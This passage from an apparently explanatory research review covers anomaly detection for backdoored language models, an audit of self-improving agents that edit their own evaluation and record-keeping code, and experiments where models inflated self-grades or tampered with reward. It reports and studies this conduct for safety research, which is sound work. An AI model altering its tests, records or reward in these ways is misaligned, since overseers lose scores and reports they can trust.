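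An evaluator who suspects tampering usually doesn't know what form it will take. Anomaly detection tries to avoid this problem by flagging cases that a model processes differently, internally, from trusted ones. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors on models with deliberately introduced quirks. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked for all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful in low-stakes settings but need to improve before anyone relies on them in high-stakes ones.

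Detectors have done better on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports scores of at least 0.98 for several types of backdoor in language models, on the same scale, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The evidence for other kinds of anomaly is preliminary. A backdoor may be easier to detect than a faked success, because its trigger switches on behaviour that never appears in trusted cases.

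Other researchers try to train models to report what they represent even where nobody can check the answers. One approach is to search for true and false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) examines the weaknesses of such methods, including that features other than truth can be prominent. One such feature could be what a typical person would believe, which would bring back the human simulator.

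*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it in deployment to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. The robot's owner might rate some floors from a blurred image, some from a sharp one and some in person. Ideally, the model would learn how ratings change as evaluators see more. But it could also learn only how these particular evaluators judge, and the theorems of Friedl and colleagues do not guarantee that it would extrapolate correctly to an evaluator it had never encountered.

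### Language-model agents that edit their own tests

The designers of the 2023 benchmark created its fake successes. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for fake successes that systems had produced themselves, using the published records of systems that rewrite their own software. A language-model agent runs inside a harness, the code that gives it tools and memory, runs it on tasks, and computes and stores its scores. In a self-improving system, a model repeatedly proposes changes to this code, and the system keeps the versions that do best. Some changes make the agent better at its tasks, while others only improve its recorded results. Wang and colleagues call the second kind harness tampering, and they also use the term for changes that break other rules about access, records or sources.

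Another language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, examined each iteration of five systems. Four of them change their own agents or workflows. The fifth, ScientistOne, carries out research and changes the workspaces it works in.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Part of the process with many of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Running the agent (42%) |
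| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | Evaluating it (59%) |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | Recording results (30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | Running the agent (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | Evaluating it (38%) |

The percentages in the second column are not rates of cheating on tests, because a finding can be a missing item or a result credited to the wrong source, and the definition ignores both intent and whether the change helped the agent. The product of the last two columns better indicates how often the systems altered their tests or records. It is about 0.55 findings per iteration in HyperAgents' evaluation code, 0.07 in AFlow's, and 0.35 in DGM's record-keeping.

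In a trial with planted edits, Luna caught 74.9% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If an iteration contained ten such harmless edits and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be about 48%. The chance is probably lower for ordinary edits, because Wang and colleagues designed the harmless ones to match the tampering ones in location and apparent purpose. Missed tampering, however, would push the true rate of tampering above the measured one. The large differences between systems are therefore more informative than the exact figures.

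Many of these changes lasted. The final best agents of HyperAgents still had an average of 5.2 findings from earlier versions, and those of DGM had 3.5. Some findings from the first ten iterations remained at the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. In AFlow, where runs lasted at most 20 iterations, the average was 0.3, and several final agents had none.

### Whether trained systems aim at reward

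Ring and Orseau's agents use the box because they choose whichever action has the highest expected utility. One objection to applying their result to trained systems is that these systems need not aim at reward. During training, reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust a network. The adjustments strengthen whatever led to the reward, which could be a habit of mopping, a liking for clean floors or a desire for high ratings. A cleaning robot that never tried the photograph in training received no reward for using it, so training did not strengthen that behaviour. If the robot had come to care about clean floors, it might avoid the photograph on purpose, because using it would leave the floor dirty.

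The AIXIjs demonstration can't count against this objection, because Aslanides programmed the agent to maximise reward. Metoyer's results support part of the objection. The agents that could reset their needs picked up a habit that brought a little reward at the time, and did not find the plan with the most reward, which was to press the reset once or twice and then solve the task. The agents whose reset did nothing eventually pressed it only about once in 25,000 steps. If the reset had then been connected without further training, they would presumably have kept ignoring it, since they had no reason to expect a reward from it.

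But the same experiments show that an agent can use a delusion box without aiming at reward. An agent that explores at random will eventually press any available button, and the training algorithm will reinforce the press if it leads to reward. Whether the robot ends up using the photograph then depends on whether it can come across the photograph in training. An evaluator who sets q too low would reward the robot for using it.

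Metoyer's agents had the working button from the start, so their behaviour does not show what a system would do if it first learned a task honestly and only later learned that it could tamper. Two experiments with language models that *Satisfied, Not Solving* cites are closer to that case. Africa and Ting found that a model gave its own work inflated grades when those grades set its reward. Denison and colleagues found that training models in environments they could exploit could lead the models to tamper with their own reward. This suggests that learning one exploit can carry over to another, which makes it less reassuring that a robot has never tried the photograph. The result does not show that the models had acquired reward as a goal, because a general habit of exploiting weaknesses could produce the same behaviour.

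The audit of self-improving agents doesn't show what the agents' goals were either, because Wang and colleagues did not judge intent. But a self-improving system chooses which versions to keep by their recorded results, so if a careless edit inflates a score, the system is more likely to keep that version and build on it, even if the model that wrote the edit had no interest in the score. To find this problem, someone would have to check the scores against work that the system could not edit, because asking whether the model wants reward would not reveal it.
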